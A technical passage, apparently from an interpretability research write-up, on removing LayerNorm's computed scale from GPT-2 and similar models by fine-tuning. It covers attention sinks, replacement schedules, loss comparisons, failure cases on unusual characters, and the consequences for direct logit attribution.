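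Another explanation concerns the large vector's function. Many attention heads place much of their attention on the first token, whatever it is, a pattern known as an attention sink. Attention weights must add up to 1, so a head with nothing relevant to attend to still has to put its weight somewhere, and the first token serves as a default. Baroni and colleagues found that 55.3% of heads in the original model gave the first token at least 30% of their attention, the threshold they used to count a head as a sink.

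Normalization links the huge entries to the attention sink. Take a vector of 4,096 numbers in which one entry is 3,000 and the rest are 1. Its σ is about 47, so after normalization the large entry is 64 and the others are 0.02. This removes nearly all the differences between this token and others with the same spike. Sun and colleagues found that such tokens differ before the spike appears but point in almost the same direction afterward. *Demystifying Singular Defects in Large Language Models* likewise found that all the high-norm tokens in a given model have very similar directions. Heads can therefore learn queries that match this one fixed vector and use it as a default in any text. Replacing σ with a constant suited to ordinary tokens would change the vector these heads rely on. With a constant of 1, the large entry would reach the attention layer as 3,000 instead of 64.

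Training experiments by Sun and colleagues suggest that a model does not need one enormous σ to have attention sinks. When they also normalized the output of each layer, the largest entry fell from 3,818 to 520, while the share of sinks fell only from 46.0% to 44.7%. A variant that normalized only the queries and keys on the input side cut the largest entry further, to 92, with 42.0% sinks. Perplexity was no worse in either case. The sinks seem to be useful to the model, whereas the extreme length looks like a side effect of normalizing only the inputs.

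Gemma 2 also normalizes the output of each layer, and the figures in the table are consistent with this result. Including the early prompt positions raises its CV from 52.7% to 99.6%, a much smaller increase than in any Llama or Qwen model. Compared with those models, Gemma's scale may therefore be less unusual at the first position but more variable at the others.

The size of the spike also depends on training details that have little to do with model quality. Without weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small, the largest entry in Sun and colleagues' model rose to 12,275. Training on twice as much text brought it down to 1,848 and improved perplexity. A constant for the first position has to be measured in each model, since even two models of identical design can differ severalfold.

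### Delimiters, end-of-text and padding tokens

In newer models, some tokens in the middle of a text also have massive activations, mostly delimiters such as full stops and newlines. Unlike the first token, a full stop can attend to everything before it. Sun and colleagues attribute its massive activations to the gain in RMSNorm. The embeddings of these delimiter tokens point in nearly the same direction as the vector of gains, so their normalized vectors are unusually long in the early attention layers. As a result, many heads at a full stop attend mainly to the full stop itself, much as a first token can attend only to itself, and the same MLP layer amplifies both.

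This makes a constant scale harder to use. A program can easily treat position zero separately, but delimiters can appear anywhere, and the mechanism does not imply that every full stop or newline produces a spike. Delimiters also count as ordinary positions under the definition used here. In Llama and Qwen, a measurement that excludes only the first token may therefore still include some enormous values, and a constant equal to the mean would be too large for the typical token. The median would be a safer choice, and a cached scale avoids the problem.

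It is unclear whether delimiters spike in GPT-2, but Heimersheim observed that norms tend to be larger on its end-of-text token. This token separates documents in GPT-2's training text, so it can occur at any position. Baroni and colleagues report that first positions and end-of-text tokens consistently show higher variance in GPT-2 models. By variance they mean σ², the variance of the entries within one vector, not how much σ differs between end-of-text tokens. Neither source gives a typical norm for end-of-text tokens outside the first position.

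The argument from predictability doesn't apply to an end-of-text token in the middle of a sequence, because that token can attend to the document before it. It might attend mostly to itself, as delimiters do in Llama, but this seems untested in GPT-2. Heimersheim doubted that the average σ of first positions would match end-of-text tokens well, though he used it for both at one stage. An ordinary constant is too small for both kinds of position, but their scales may differ.

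Padding tokens fill up short prompts so that all prompts in a batch have the same length. Heimersheim and Turner found that the norms of padding tokens follow an irregular curve like that of a leading end-of-text token. They gave the same explanation, that a padding token attends to no other position, so its vector is always the same apart from its position embedding. Errors at these positions do little harm, since real tokens normally can't attend to padding and nobody scores the predictions made there. But padding matters when computing the constant, because if half the positions in a batch are padding, an average over all positions gives the padding as much weight as the text.

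## Replacing the scale with a constant and fine-tuning GPT-2

The spread of σ at GPT-2's ordinary positions seems to be unpublished, but researchers have replaced the scale with constants in the model and measured the loss. The most direct evidence is the loss just after a replacement, before training has adapted the weights.

### How far the loss jumps

In 2024, Heimersheim replaced the scales of GPT-2 Small with constants in stages while fine-tuning the model on OpenWebText. Each replacement raised the loss from about 3.0 nats to 3.5, and sometimes to about 5.0. This lowered the typical probability of the correct token from 5% to 3%, or in the worse cases to 0.7%, which is still far better than chance. Within 10 to 100 training steps, the loss usually returned to between 3.0 and 3.1. When he changed too much at once, the loss jumped to about 8.0 and usually did not recover.

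A model can recover even from a large jump in loss. *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning* also reports stepwise runs in which the loss spiked to about 20 and training still brought it back to roughly its original value.

These jumps are also hard to convert into an error for a single constant, because each one started from a model that had already adapted to earlier constants, and some replacements covered several layers. A simpler test would replace one scale at a time with a constant in the original GPT-2 and measure the loss without any training, but there seem to be no published results from such a test.

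### Heimersheim's procedure

GPT-2 Small has 25 normalization steps, but Heimersheim had 37 scales to replace because he split each attention layer's normalization in two, one for the queries and keys and one for the values. The queries, keys and values are computed from the same normalized vector with separate weight matrices, so each constant can still be absorbed into the weights.

Each scale started with two constants, σ̄₀ for first positions and σ̄ for the rest. After about 200 training steps with LayerNorm intact, the procedure went as follows:

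1. He replaced the scales before the MLP layers, using σ̄₀ at the first position and σ̄ everywhere else.
2. He replaced the scales before the queries and keys in the same way.
3. He replaced the scales before the values. Here he used σ̄₀ for end-of-text tokens too, wherever they occurred.
4. He replaced the final scale, before the unembedding.
5. He dropped the special treatment of end-of-text tokens.
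6. He dropped σ̄₀ at the first position as well, which left one constant per scale.

He found this order by trial and error. The MLP scales were usually easier to replace than the attention scales, and the scales for the values were much harder to replace than those for the queries and keys. The order of the blocks mattered less. When he replaced the MLP scales in different orders, the loss differed along the way but ended up about the same.

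Replacing the final scale raised the loss only slightly when he did it last, but much more when he did it first. In one run that began with the final scale, the loss was still 3.138 after 400 steps, although that run also skipped the initial training with LayerNorm intact. Replacing it last may have worked better because the earlier constants had already pushed the model towards more even lengths, so σ varied less at the final layer.

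Heimersheim published five schedules. The crudest replaced 36 of the 37 scales at step 50 and left only the final one for later. This did not break the model, but its loss on held-out OpenWebText never fell below 3.1 afterwards. Replacing every scale at once did break the model. The 36-scale run may have avoided this because it still computed the final scale, or because it kept the special constants until step 200. The experiments do not separate these two explanations.

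At the other extreme, one schedule made every change in a separate step, including the removal of each special constant in each block. It avoided large spikes but did not produce the best model. Heimersheim suggests the changes may still have been too close together.

### Why end-of-text tokens needed a larger constant

Heimersheim could not replace the scales on the value path until he gave end-of-text tokens the first-position constant. He could use the ordinary constant for these tokens when replacing the other scales. End-of-text tokens evidently have a σ well above the average, but ignoring the difference does serious harm only where the model computes values.

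A likely reason is that attention passes an error in one token's value vector to every later token that attends to it. Suppose an end-of-text token has a σ ten times the constant, and a head gives it 40% of its attention. Leaving biases aside, its value vector comes out ten times too long, so it adds 4 times the vector's proper length to the head's output instead of 0.4 times. An error in the token's key has less effect, because it can raise the attention weight from 40% to at most 100%. An error at the input of an MLP layer changes only that token's residual vector until a later attention layer reads it.

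Heimersheim doubted that σ̄₀ suited end-of-text tokens, since the first position in his data usually held a different token. He wondered how much of the benefit came just from dividing by a larger number. The experiment does not show how large the constant for these tokens should be.

The ratio between the two constants matters more than their absolute size, because the gain can offset only an error shared by all tokens. If σ̄₀ is twice as large as it should be relative to σ̄, the normalized vectors at first positions are half as long as they should be relative to those at other positions.

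### A bug at the first position

Heimersheim's original code had a bug that kept it from correctly applying the special treatment at the first position, so the evidence about that position is weaker than it looks. The team that later scaled up the method fixed the bug, and removing layer normalization then went more smoothly, as one would expect if the first position needs its own constant.

However, dropping the special treatment at the end now almost always caused a spike from which the model did not recover. This makes sense because a model trained with a separate constant is then exposed to the entire, nearly tenfold error in a single step. The original runs may have survived this stage because the bug had already exposed the model to part of the error.

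The bug also makes the loss jumps described above harder to interpret. Most of each jump would come from the other positions if the first position had a working constant, but without one, the first position could account for a large part of it.

### Scaling up to GPT-2 XL

Baroni and colleagues removed the scales from all four GPT-2 models. They kept Heimersheim's order but did not give the first position its own constant. Their constant is an average over all tokens in a batch, so it is close to right for ordinary tokens but has a large error for the first token, which training has to remove.

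An early version of their protocol worked for GPT-2 Small but failed on larger models. They made two main changes.

Heimersheim measured his constants before training began, but σ drifts as the weights change, so a constant can be out of date by the time it replaces σ. If the mean σ has risen by 20% in the meantime, the normalized vectors of ordinary tokens come out about 20% too long. Baroni and colleagues recomputed the average σ for every batch and fixed it only at the moment of replacement. For Large and XL, they used a moving average over recent batches because a single batch gave a less reliable estimate. Recomputing the average keeps the constant up to date but doesn't account for how σ varies between tokens.

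**An auxiliary loss.** They added a penalty on differences in scale between positions:

L_aux = λ · E[(σ_{b,s} − σ̂)²]

Here σ_{b,s} is the scale at position s of sequence b, measured at the final normalization, and E is the average over every position in the batch. The target σ̂ is the average scale over all positions except the first position and end-of-text tokens, which are left out because their scales are consistently larger. The penalty still includes these positions, so training pulls their scales towards σ̂.

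For example, suppose the ordinary positions in a 1,024-token sequence have an average σ of 10 with a standard deviation of 1, and the first position has a σ of 100. With λ = 0.1, the value used for Small and Medium, the first position adds 0.1 × 90²/1,024 ≈ 0.79 to the loss. All the ordinary positions together add about 0.1, so the penalty acts mainly on extreme positions, even though they are rare.

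Baroni and colleagues lowered λ to 0.03 for Large and 0.01 for XL. They do not explain the choice, but the penalty depends on absolute differences in σ, so a model with longer residual vectors needs a smaller λ to keep the penalty equally strong.

The auxiliary loss fell quickly at the start of fine-tuning. While the final LayerNorm is intact, the length of the last residual vector has practically no effect on the logits, so fine-tuning can even out these lengths without changing the predictions much. The main loss curves also had fewer spikes when the auxiliary loss was included.

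Training with constants is apparently enough to eliminate the first token's exceptional length. After layer normalization was removed, the first token's norm in GPT-2 Medium stayed between about 300 and 500 at every layer, instead of jumping to 3,600. Baroni and colleagues saw the same basic change in runs without the penalty. Adding the penalty makes the transition smoother.

### The schedules

The table compares the best schedule in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning* with two from Baroni and colleagues. The numbers are training steps of about half a million tokens each.

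| Change | Small, Heimersheim | Small, Baroni and colleagues | XL, Baroni and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP scales | 200–420, every 20 | 20–42, every 2 | 50–238, every 4 |
| Query and key scales | 440–660, every 20 | 44–66, every 2 | 242–430, every 4 |
| Value scales | 680–1,010, every 30 | 68–101, every 3 | 434–716, every 6 |
| Final scale | 1,040 | 104 | 722 |
| End-of-text constant dropped | 1,060 | not used | not used |
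| First-position constant dropped | 1,160 | not used | not used |
| Length of fine-tuning | 1,200 | 300 | 800 |

In GPT-2 Small, the later schedule replaces all 37 scales within 84 steps, about a tenth of the time Heimersheim needed. GPT-2 XL has 48 blocks and therefore 145 scales, which take 672 steps to replace. It also needed a lower peak learning rate, 0.0001 instead of 0.0006. The whole run took 26 hours on a GPU, compared with 1.5 hours for Small.

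In some runs, Baroni and colleagues could replace the MLP scales in all layers at once, without these gaps, and likewise the query and key scales. Only the value scales always needed gaps. A constant therefore seems to be a tolerable approximation at the inputs of MLP layers, queries and keys, provided that training continues afterwards. This is indirect evidence that σ does not vary enormously at most positions there, but the CV would still need to be measured.

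### Exploding gradients on the value path

The largest spikes in the loss came when Baroni and colleagues replaced the MLP scales with constants. They replaced these scales first, so the spikes may be large because the model had not yet adjusted to any constants, rather than because MLP layers are the most sensitive.

The most common failure came later, while they were replacing the value scales. The gradients exploded, either in a single step or in a cascade over several steps, and the loss sometimes rose too high to recover. Replacing the value scales could cause smaller loss spikes and still end more runs, because a spike measures the immediate damage to predictions, and exploding gradients prevent training from repairing it.

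Long vectors are probably dangerous here because they enlarge the gradient. The gradient for a weight matrix is a sum over tokens of each token's input vector multiplied by its error signal. LayerNorm, ignoring its gain, gives all input vectors the same length. When a constant replaces σ, a token whose σ is ten times the constant contributes ten times as much for the same error signal. On the value path, a token's error signal also sums contributions from every later token that attends to it. Many heads attend heavily to the first token, so it can have one of the largest error signals as well as the longest vector.

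The team also suspected that the explosions came from a mismatch between the constant and the actual scale. Spacing out the replacements helped with the gradual cascades, since training had time to shrink the mismatch before the next change. It helped less with sudden failures, and the team found it worth keeping checkpoints to restart from.

### A slower replication in a modified GPT-2

Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, applied sequential removal to a model the size of GPT-2 Small with two changes. Its attention layers used sparsemax, which sets many attention weights to exactly zero, and its MLP layers used LeakyReLU, a function made of two straight lines, instead of GELU. Somani wanted a network simple enough for a computer to prove facts about its behaviour, and LayerNorm's square root and division made such proofs harder.

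The run lasted 5,000 steps and replaced the last of the 25 scales at step 3,400. By then it had processed about 890 million tokens, around 16 times as many as Baroni and colleagues needed to reach the same point in GPT-2 Small. The final loss on OpenWebText was only 0.0087 nats above the starting model's, but the increase may have been this small partly because of the extra training. The result does show that the procedure doesn't depend on softmax or GELU.

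Somani also checked that the constants can be folded into the neighbouring weights. Rounding in a 16-bit number format initially made the folded model's outputs appear different. When he folded the weights at 64-bit precision and compared the models before and after folding at 32-bit precision, the largest difference in any logit was 0.000066.

### Replacing every scale gradually

All these procedures switch each scale from computed to constant in one step. Heimersheim had briefly explored blending the two and suggested it as a way to reduce the spikes. Kanavalau and colleagues built their method on this idea. For a residual vector x, their replacement for LayerNorm is

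TaperLN(x; g) = g · γ ⊙ (x − μ)/σ + (1 − g) · c · γ̃ ⊙ (x − μ) + β

The gate g is a single number shared by all the tapered layers. At g = 1 each layer is an ordinary LayerNorm, and at g = 0 it multiplies the centred vector by a constant c instead of dividing it by σ. The vector γ̃ is a second gain, copied from γ when g starts to decrease from 1, and both remain trainable. Each layer has its own c, which is estimated by least squares while g is still 1 and then kept fixed.

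While γ̃ still equals γ, the formula shows how the gate limits the error. With s = 1/c as the equivalent constant scale, the output before adding β is the correct one multiplied by

g + (1 − g) · σ/s

After an abrupt switch, a token whose σ is ten times s would come out at ten times its proper length. At g = 0.99 it is 9% too long, and at g = 0.5 it is 5.5 times its proper length. A token whose σ is 10% above s is 0.1% too long at g = 0.99 and 5% too long at g = 0.5.

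The gate follows a cosine curve, so it falls slowly at first. In GPT-2 Small it falls from 1 to 0 between steps 25 and 100. One step into this period, the normalized vector of the token with ten times the usual σ would be only 0.4% too long, and after ten steps it would be 39% too long. Training can therefore start to shrink the token's σ while the error is still small. In GPT-2 XL, the gate falls between steps 50 and 700. Kanavalau and colleagues chose these periods to roughly match the earlier schedules, so these periods don't show how quickly a gate could close.

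This method does not remove the scales in any order, and it uses no special constant for first positions or end-of-text tokens. But it worked on all four GPT-2 models, with final losses in the same range as those from staged removal, so no scale has to be removed before another. Replacing all the scales at once failed in Heimersheim's runs, probably because the change was sudden and the long vectors at exceptional positions reached every layer at full size before any weight could adapt.

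The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the gate, because the GPT-2 runs with the gate also used an auxiliary loss that held the final scale near a fixed target, and Kanavalau and colleagues did not test an abrupt switch with that loss. Their default version kept the final LayerNorm. The version that replaced it too worked on all four models, but they describe it as more fragile.

They used the same gate to train small models from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories. The gate stayed at 1 for the first 5% of training and closed over the rest, so these models also learned with a computed scale before they had to work without it.

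### Why Dynamic Tanh is a different test

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers without Normalization*, replaced each normalization layer with Dynamic Tanh, γ ⊙ tanh(αx) + β, where α is one learned number per layer. This does not test a constant scale, because tanh also squashes large entries, which multiplying by a constant cannot do. Stollenwerk (2025), in *On the Mathematical Relationship Between Layer Normalization and Dynamic Activation Functions*, shows this difference by deriving Dynamic Tanh from RMSNorm. The derivation replaces the vector's norm with a constant but keeps a limit on how large each entry can become.

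One experiment by Zhu and colleagues comes closer to a constant scale. They removed the tanh and kept α, which leaves a learned constant multiplier in each layer. Training diverged in both image models they tried, after the models had reached 58.5% and 61.0% accuracy. Unlike GPT-2 and the TinyStories models, these networks were trained from the first step without a computed scale.

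## How well GPT-2 works without the computed scale, and what that shows

Fine-tuning can keep GPT-2 working when every computed scale is replaced, but the resulting models might still predict text worse than models that keep LayerNorm. The table compares five versions of each GPT-2 model by cross-entropy loss. The original is the model OpenAI released. Baroni and colleagues trained the vanilla fine-tuned model, which keeps its LayerNorm, and the LN-free model. Kanavalau and colleagues trained the two gated models, one that still computes the scale at the final LayerNorm and one that computes no scales.

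| Model | Text | Original | Vanilla fine-tuned | LN-free | Gated, final LayerNorm kept | Gated, every scale replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | OpenWebText | 3.1006 | 3.0126 | 3.0797 | 3.0584 | 3.0685 |
| Small | Filtered Pile | 2.7899 | 2.8112 | 2.8757 | 2.8374 | 2.8416 |
| Medium | OpenWebText | 2.8145 | 2.7390 | 2.7642 | 2.7550 | 2.7715 |
| Medium | Filtered Pile | 2.5390 | 2.5724 | 2.6352 | 2.5936 | 2.6191 |
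| Large | OpenWebText | 2.6623 | 2.6240 | 2.6384 | 2.6277 | 2.6230 |
| Large | Filtered Pile | 2.4347 | 2.5074 | 2.5159 | 2.4910 | 2.4814 |
| XL | OpenWebText | 2.5567 | 2.4799 | 2.5052 | 2.5144 | 2.5305 |
| XL | Filtered Pile | 2.3739 | 2.3821 | 2.3992 | 2.3844 | 2.4000 |

The OpenWebText figures come from held-out text of the same kind as the fine-tuning data. The Pile covers more kinds of writing, including computer code and court opinions. Baroni and colleagues made the filtered version by dropping every sequence containing a token that they found in The Pile but not in OpenWebText.

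### Measuring the cost against the right model

On OpenWebText, all four LN-free models have a lower loss than the original GPT-2, with XL improving by 0.05 nats. The improvement comes from a few hundred training steps on OpenWebText, which differs slightly from the web pages OpenAI used to train GPT-2. XL improves more, by 0.08 nats, when it gets this extra training with its LayerNorm intact. The extra training therefore more than offsets the increase in loss from removing the computed scale.

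On the filtered Pile, the adaptation instead raises the loss. The LN-free Large model is 0.081 nats worse than the original there, but the vanilla model is already 0.073 worse, so only the remaining 0.0085 can come from removing LayerNorm. This makes the published gaps easy to misread. Baroni and colleagues print each LN-free loss with its distance from the best of the three models, which on the filtered Pile is always the original. Their online summary repeats those distances beside the vanilla losses, where a reader could mistake 0.081 for the effect of removing LayerNorm from Large.

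The vanilla model is the right control because it was trained for the same number of steps with the same learning rate schedule. However, it was trained without the auxiliary loss, so the difference between the two models includes any drop in performance caused by that loss.

By this measure, removing LayerNorm raises the loss on OpenWebText by 0.067 nats in Small, 0.025 in Medium, 0.014 in Large and 0.025 in XL. On the filtered Pile, the increases are 0.065, 0.063, 0.009 and 0.017. For Small, an increase of 0.067 nats lowers the typical probability of the correct token from 4.9% to 4.6%. This increase is about a quarter of the 0.27-nat gap between the vanilla Small and Medium models.

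The increase in loss tends to be smaller in the larger models, but it does not fall steadily, and differences of a hundredth of a nat mean little here. On a sample of 1,000 sequences from the filtered Pile, Baroni and colleagues measured losses of 2.540 for vanilla XL and 2.568 for LN-free XL, each with a 95% confidence interval of about ±0.008. Those intervals reflect the choice of text but not the variation between training runs, which would take several runs of each model to measure.

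### Whether more training closes the gap

GPT-2 Small was fine-tuned for 300 steps of 524,288 tokens each, or about 157 million tokens. GPT-2 XL was fine-tuned for 800 steps of 516,096 tokens each, or about 413 million. XL has 12 times as many parameters as Small but used only 2.6 times as much data. Baroni and colleagues put these amounts at 0.3% to 1% of the original training data.

The gap between the LN-free and vanilla models stayed about the same throughout fine-tuning, although the researchers had expected longer fine-tuning to close it. They take this as a sign that LayerNorm gives a small, lasting benefit that further fine-tuning can't replace. In the online summary, they are less certain of the cause and suggest that damage from the removal procedure could also contribute.

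The gated models give some support to that suggestion. In Small, replacing every scale gradually raised the loss by 0.056 nats on OpenWebText, compared with 0.067 without gating, and by 0.030 on the filtered Pile, compared with 0.065. Both versions end with constants everywhere, so at least part of the larger increase must come from the replacement procedure. In XL, however, the gated version did worse on OpenWebText, with an increase of 0.051 compared with 0.025, and the two versions were practically equal on the filtered Pile.

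The gated Large model with every scale replaced has a lower loss than the vanilla one, by 0.001 nats on OpenWebText and 0.026 on the filtered Pile. This is weak evidence that Large works better without LayerNorm, because Kanavalau and colleagues took the vanilla losses from the earlier work instead of training their own control. Any difference in how the two teams prepared the data or ran the training therefore also affects the comparison.

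Comparing the two gated versions avoids this problem and isolates the effect of the final scale. Across the table's eight rows, replacing that scale as well changes the loss by −0.010 to +0.026 nats.

The TinyStories models have properly matched baselines, with six random seeds for each size. Replacing every scale except the final normalization's raised the loss from 2.154 to 2.185 in the models with 1 million parameters and from 1.277 to 1.286 in those with 30 million. The standard deviation between seeds was about 0.002 at the larger size, so even an increase of 0.009 is unlikely to be chance. When the final scale was replaced too, the 30-million-parameter models had a loss of 1.287. At 9 million parameters, Kanavalau and colleagues left out one of the six runs with every scale replaced because its loss was unusually high.

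These experiments don't show whether the gap is permanent. The gate reaches zero only at the end of training, so the models have almost no time to adapt to purely constant scales. The loss curves also separate mainly near the end. Training for longer with the gate at zero would test this better.

### A cost of 0.0087 in a modified GPT-2

The small increase that Somani measured in the sparsemax model, 0.0087 nats, took its loss on OpenWebText from 3.1969 to 3.2056.

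The increase isn't comparable with the 0.067 for GPT-2 Small. Somani had no control run with LayerNorm intact and compares the finished model with the one that entered the run, whereas 0.067 is the difference from a model that had the same extra training. If we compared GPT-2 Small with its own starting point, removal would appear to improve it by 0.021 nats. Somani's model was already adapted to OpenWebText, so it had less to gain from more of the same text, but the run still trained it on another 1.31 billion tokens, over eight times as many as GPT-2 Small received.

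On WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, perplexity fell from 57.2 to 52.5 (0.085 nats) during the run that removed LayerNorm. Somani notes that this is a single run and that the additional fine-tuning may explain part of the improvement. If the same training would also have lowered the OpenWebText loss of a model with LayerNorm, then removing LayerNorm increases that loss by more than 0.0087.

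The result is more convincing as a comparison with another way of simplifying the network. Somani also trained a model from scratch with BandNorm, a substitute for LayerNorm that avoids square roots and division. Its loss was 3.318, 0.112 nats higher than that of the model that was trained with LayerNorm and had it removed afterward.

### The failure on unfamiliar characters

On the unfiltered Pile, LN-free XL has an average loss of 130.2 nats, compared with 2.44 for the original. But its median loss is 1.09, close to the original's 1.01, and the range that contains 99.9% of its losses ends at 49 nats, compared with 43 for the original. Baroni and colleagues traced the high average to three of the 10,000 test sequences. If every sequence had the full 1,024 tokens, the loss in those three must average over 400,000 nats per token.

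One of the three sequences begins with part of a court opinion, one with Go source code, and one with a software licence followed by C++ code. All three contain characters or character combinations that do not occur in OpenWebText, such as a tab or a page break directly after a line break. In each, the first token with a loss above 50 nats comes straight after a line break.

The model sometimes works for many tokens before it fails. In the Go code, the first tab had a loss of 51 nats, but the losses then mostly returned to an ordinary range for about 120 tokens. A few tokens into a later function, the loss jumped from 11 to about 600,000 nats from one token to the next. It stayed above 6,000 nats at every later token that Baroni and colleagues list from this sequence.

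A loss of 600,000 nats means that the correct token's logit was about 600,000 below the highest one. An ordinary GPT-2 can't produce such logits, because its final LayerNorm gives every vector the same length (40 in XL) before applying the gain. The other LayerNorms set the same limit on what enters each attention and MLP layer. A constant scale removes this limit, so a vector that is ten times too long enters the next layer ten times too long, and the layer's output tends to grow with it. If the error in an abnormal vector's length grew by a factor of 1.3 in each of XL's 48 blocks, the vector would end up about 300,000 times too long. Later tokens that attend to it would then pick up part of the error, which would explain why the losses stay high. Baroni and colleagues did not trace the failure through the layers, so this explanation is untested.

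Unfamiliar characters alone are not enough to cause the failure, since the vanilla XL model was fine-tuned on the same data and reached a normal loss of 2.467. The missing tokens are also common in The Pile. In a million sequences, the tab occurs over four million times and a token for two line breaks over a million times, so LN-free XL evidently handles most of these occurrences.

Constant scales don't always lead to such a failure either. The gated XL model with every scale replaced had a loss of 2.650 on the unfiltered Pile, which is 0.18 nats worse than vanilla XL but far below 130. But there were only three failures in 10,000 sequences, so a model could easily pass on one sample and fail on another.

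The filtered Pile is therefore a favourable test, since the filter removes the text most likely to cause problems. In GPT-2 Large too, the LN-free version's loss was only 0.009 nats higher than vanilla's on the filtered Pile, but 0.127 higher on the unfiltered one. The loss of the gated version that keeps its final LayerNorm was 0.016 nats lower than vanilla's with the filter and 0.163 higher without it. When these models are used on code or text with unusual formatting, checking the loss of each sequence is safer than relying on an average.

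### Pythia and larger models

The published losses all come from GPT-2, its modified relative, and the small TinyStories models. Baroni and colleagues adapted their code to Pythia and adjusted the training settings, but reported in 2025 that they had run out of time to finish. In the slides for *Small Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2026), the conference version of their paper, Baroni, Khara and colleagues list as follow-up work whether removal generalizes "beyond GPT-2 XL (and Pythia)". The wording suggests that removal worked in at least one Pythia model, but the slides contain no Pythia losses, and there seem to be none elsewhere.

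GPT-2 XL, with 1.5 billion parameters, seems to be the largest model with a published loss after every computed scale was removed. Baroni and colleagues argue that larger models are feasible because the amount of fine-tuning data grows more slowly than the number of parameters. Extrapolating the trend from Small to XL would give roughly 1.8 billion fine-tuning tokens for a model with 70 billion parameters, which a large laboratory could afford. But the trend is based on four models from one family, and the step counts are choices that worked, not measured minimums. Baroni and colleagues say they lack the data for a reliable scaling law. Large and XL also needed a lot of expensive tuning before their runs succeeded.

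The computed scale might also be harder to remove from newer designs because, in Llama and Qwen, full stops and line breaks in the middle of a text can have enormous residual vectors. Fine-tuning would have to shrink these as well as the first token's. The TinyStories models share several features with Llama, including RMSNorm, but the largest has 30 million parameters.

### From LN-free models back to the originals

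In July 2025, Baroni and colleagues concluded from their models' losses that LayerNorm "cannot play a substantial role in language modeling". By September, a workshop version claimed only that LayerNorm is "not essential at inference" for comparable performance in language modelling. The 2026 version limits the claim to "these models" and adds the word "Small" to the start of its title, *Small Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*.

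The narrower wording is better for two reasons. First, results from GPT-2 are weak evidence about models hundreds of times larger. Second, showing that a model can work without the computed scale doesn't show that the original model makes no use of it. The original may use the scale for something that a slightly different network does another way, or omits with only slightly worse performance. For example, GPT-2 contains neurons that adjust its confidence by changing the final scale. These neurons have the same characteristic weights in the LN-free models, but removing them there has practically no effect on the loss.

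The losses show that a few hundred steps of training can find weights that work with constants in place of σ, but not that constants are accurate with the original GPT-2 weights. The jumps of half a nat or more just after a replacement are more direct evidence on that question, and they are much less favourable to freezing σ.

Fine-tuning also changed the scale that the constant approximates. In the original GPT-2 models, the first token's norm grows sharply in attention layer 2 of Small, layer 3 of Medium and layers 7 to 13 of XL, then falls back towards its earlier value in the last layers. This growth is absent from the LN-free models, and in Medium the norm stays at about 300 to 500 instead of reaching 3,600. A constant suited to a norm of 500 would make the first token's normalized vector 7.2 times too long at its peak in the original Medium, but at most 40% too short in the LN-free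 version. The constant is a better approximation in the LN-free model because fine-tuning has removed the very large norms that it fits worst.

The vanilla Medium model keeps the jump to 3,600, so the change comes from removing LayerNorm and not from a few hundred more training steps on OpenWebText. We therefore can't assume that the original model has the same spread of σ as an LN-free model.

Attention also changed, but less. The share of heads that act as attention sinks fell from 55.3% in the original Medium model to 45.3% in the LN-free one. The 95% confidence intervals (53.1% to 58.1% and 42.0% to 48.5%) do not overlap. Baroni and colleagues do not report this share for the vanilla model, so fine-tuning alone could account for part of the drop.

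The first token's peak norm fell by at least 86%, but most of the attention sinks survived. Baroni and colleagues infer that the models have other ways to favour the first position. One candidate, which seems untested, is GPT-2's position embedding. It adds a learned vector at position zero that attention heads could recognize by its direction. Whatever the mechanism, a researcher who studied attention sinks only in the LN-free model would miss how they work in the original, where the first token's vector is several times longer than the others.

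There is also evidence that much of the network stays the same. Attribution patching of the residual stream gave very similar results in the original, vanilla and LN-free models on 480 prompts that test whether GPT-2 Small can work out which of two people a sentence refers to. These prompts cover only one task, which is limited evidence for a general claim, and Baroni and colleagues recommend using the LN-free models "with caution" as stand-ins for the originals.

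Somani draws this line more strictly. After removing the normalizations, Somani replaced an attention head with a short program and proved that a circuit with three connections chooses the right closing quotation mark on all 1,280 prompts in a fixed list. The constant final scale made part of the proof simple. Without a final normalization, the logits are linear in the last residual vector, so if each entry of that vector changes by at most ε, the lead of token y over token t can shrink by at most

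ε · Σᵢ |u_{y,i} − u_{t,i}|

where u_y and u_t are the two tokens' columns in the unembedding. The choice is safe as long as the lead is larger than this. On every prompt it survived changes of up to 0.015 per entry. Somani claims this only for the modified network, and explicitly not for the unmodified model.

A finding from an LN-free model can be a good hypothesis about the original model. To test it, a researcher can repeat the intervention in the original and let the model recompute σ. If the finding doesn't hold there, repeating the intervention in the vanilla model helps explain why. If the finding doesn't hold in the vanilla model either, removing LayerNorm probably produced it. If it holds in both the LN-free and vanilla models, which were both fine-tuned, the extra training on OpenWebText is the more likely cause.

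## Why a cached scale can mislead when a component is removed

When a component is removed from an ordinary GPT-2, the model recomputes the scale σ, which rescales everything that remains. Direct logit attribution leaves out this rescaling because it divides by the cached scale. The rescaling doesn't occur in an LN-free model, which divides by the same numbers whichever component is removed.

### Direct effect and direct logit attribution

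Let r be the last residual vector at one position, c the output that one attention head or MLP layer added to it, and u the unembedding direction for one token. Assume that r and c are centred and that u already includes the gain. The bias adds the same amount to the logit before and after the removal, so it cancels. If σ is the original scale and σ′ the scale of r − c, the two measures are

DLA(c) = c·u/σ

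DE(c) = r·u/σ − (r − c)·u/σ′

Writing r·u as c·u + (r − c)·u and subtracting gives

DE(c) − DLA(c) = ((r − c)·u)(1/σ − 1/σ′)

The component's own contribution c·u has dropped out. The difference is everything else that feeds the logit, multiplied by the change in 1/σ.

Suppose the component adds 0.2 to a logit at the original scale and everything else adds 14.8, for a total of 15. Direct logit attribution gives 0.2. If removing the component lowers σ by 1%, the contribution from everything else rises to 14.8/0.99, or about 14.95. The logit then falls by only about 0.05, so the direct effect is a quarter of the attribution.

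If the removal raised σ by 1% instead, the rest would shrink to 14.65 and the direct effect would be 0.35. If it lowered σ by 2%, the rest would grow to 15.10, so removing a component that pushes the logit up would raise the logit. Removal lowers a positive logit only when the component's share of the logit, here 0.2/15 or 1.3%, is larger than the percentage fall in σ.

A cached scale is much less misleading when the component's contribution is large. If the component had added 5 of the 15 logits, a 1% fall in σ would give a direct effect of 4.90 instead of 5.

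The change in σ depends on the component's length and on how far it points along r:

(σ′/σ)² = 1 − 2(r·c)/‖r‖² + ‖c‖²/‖r‖²

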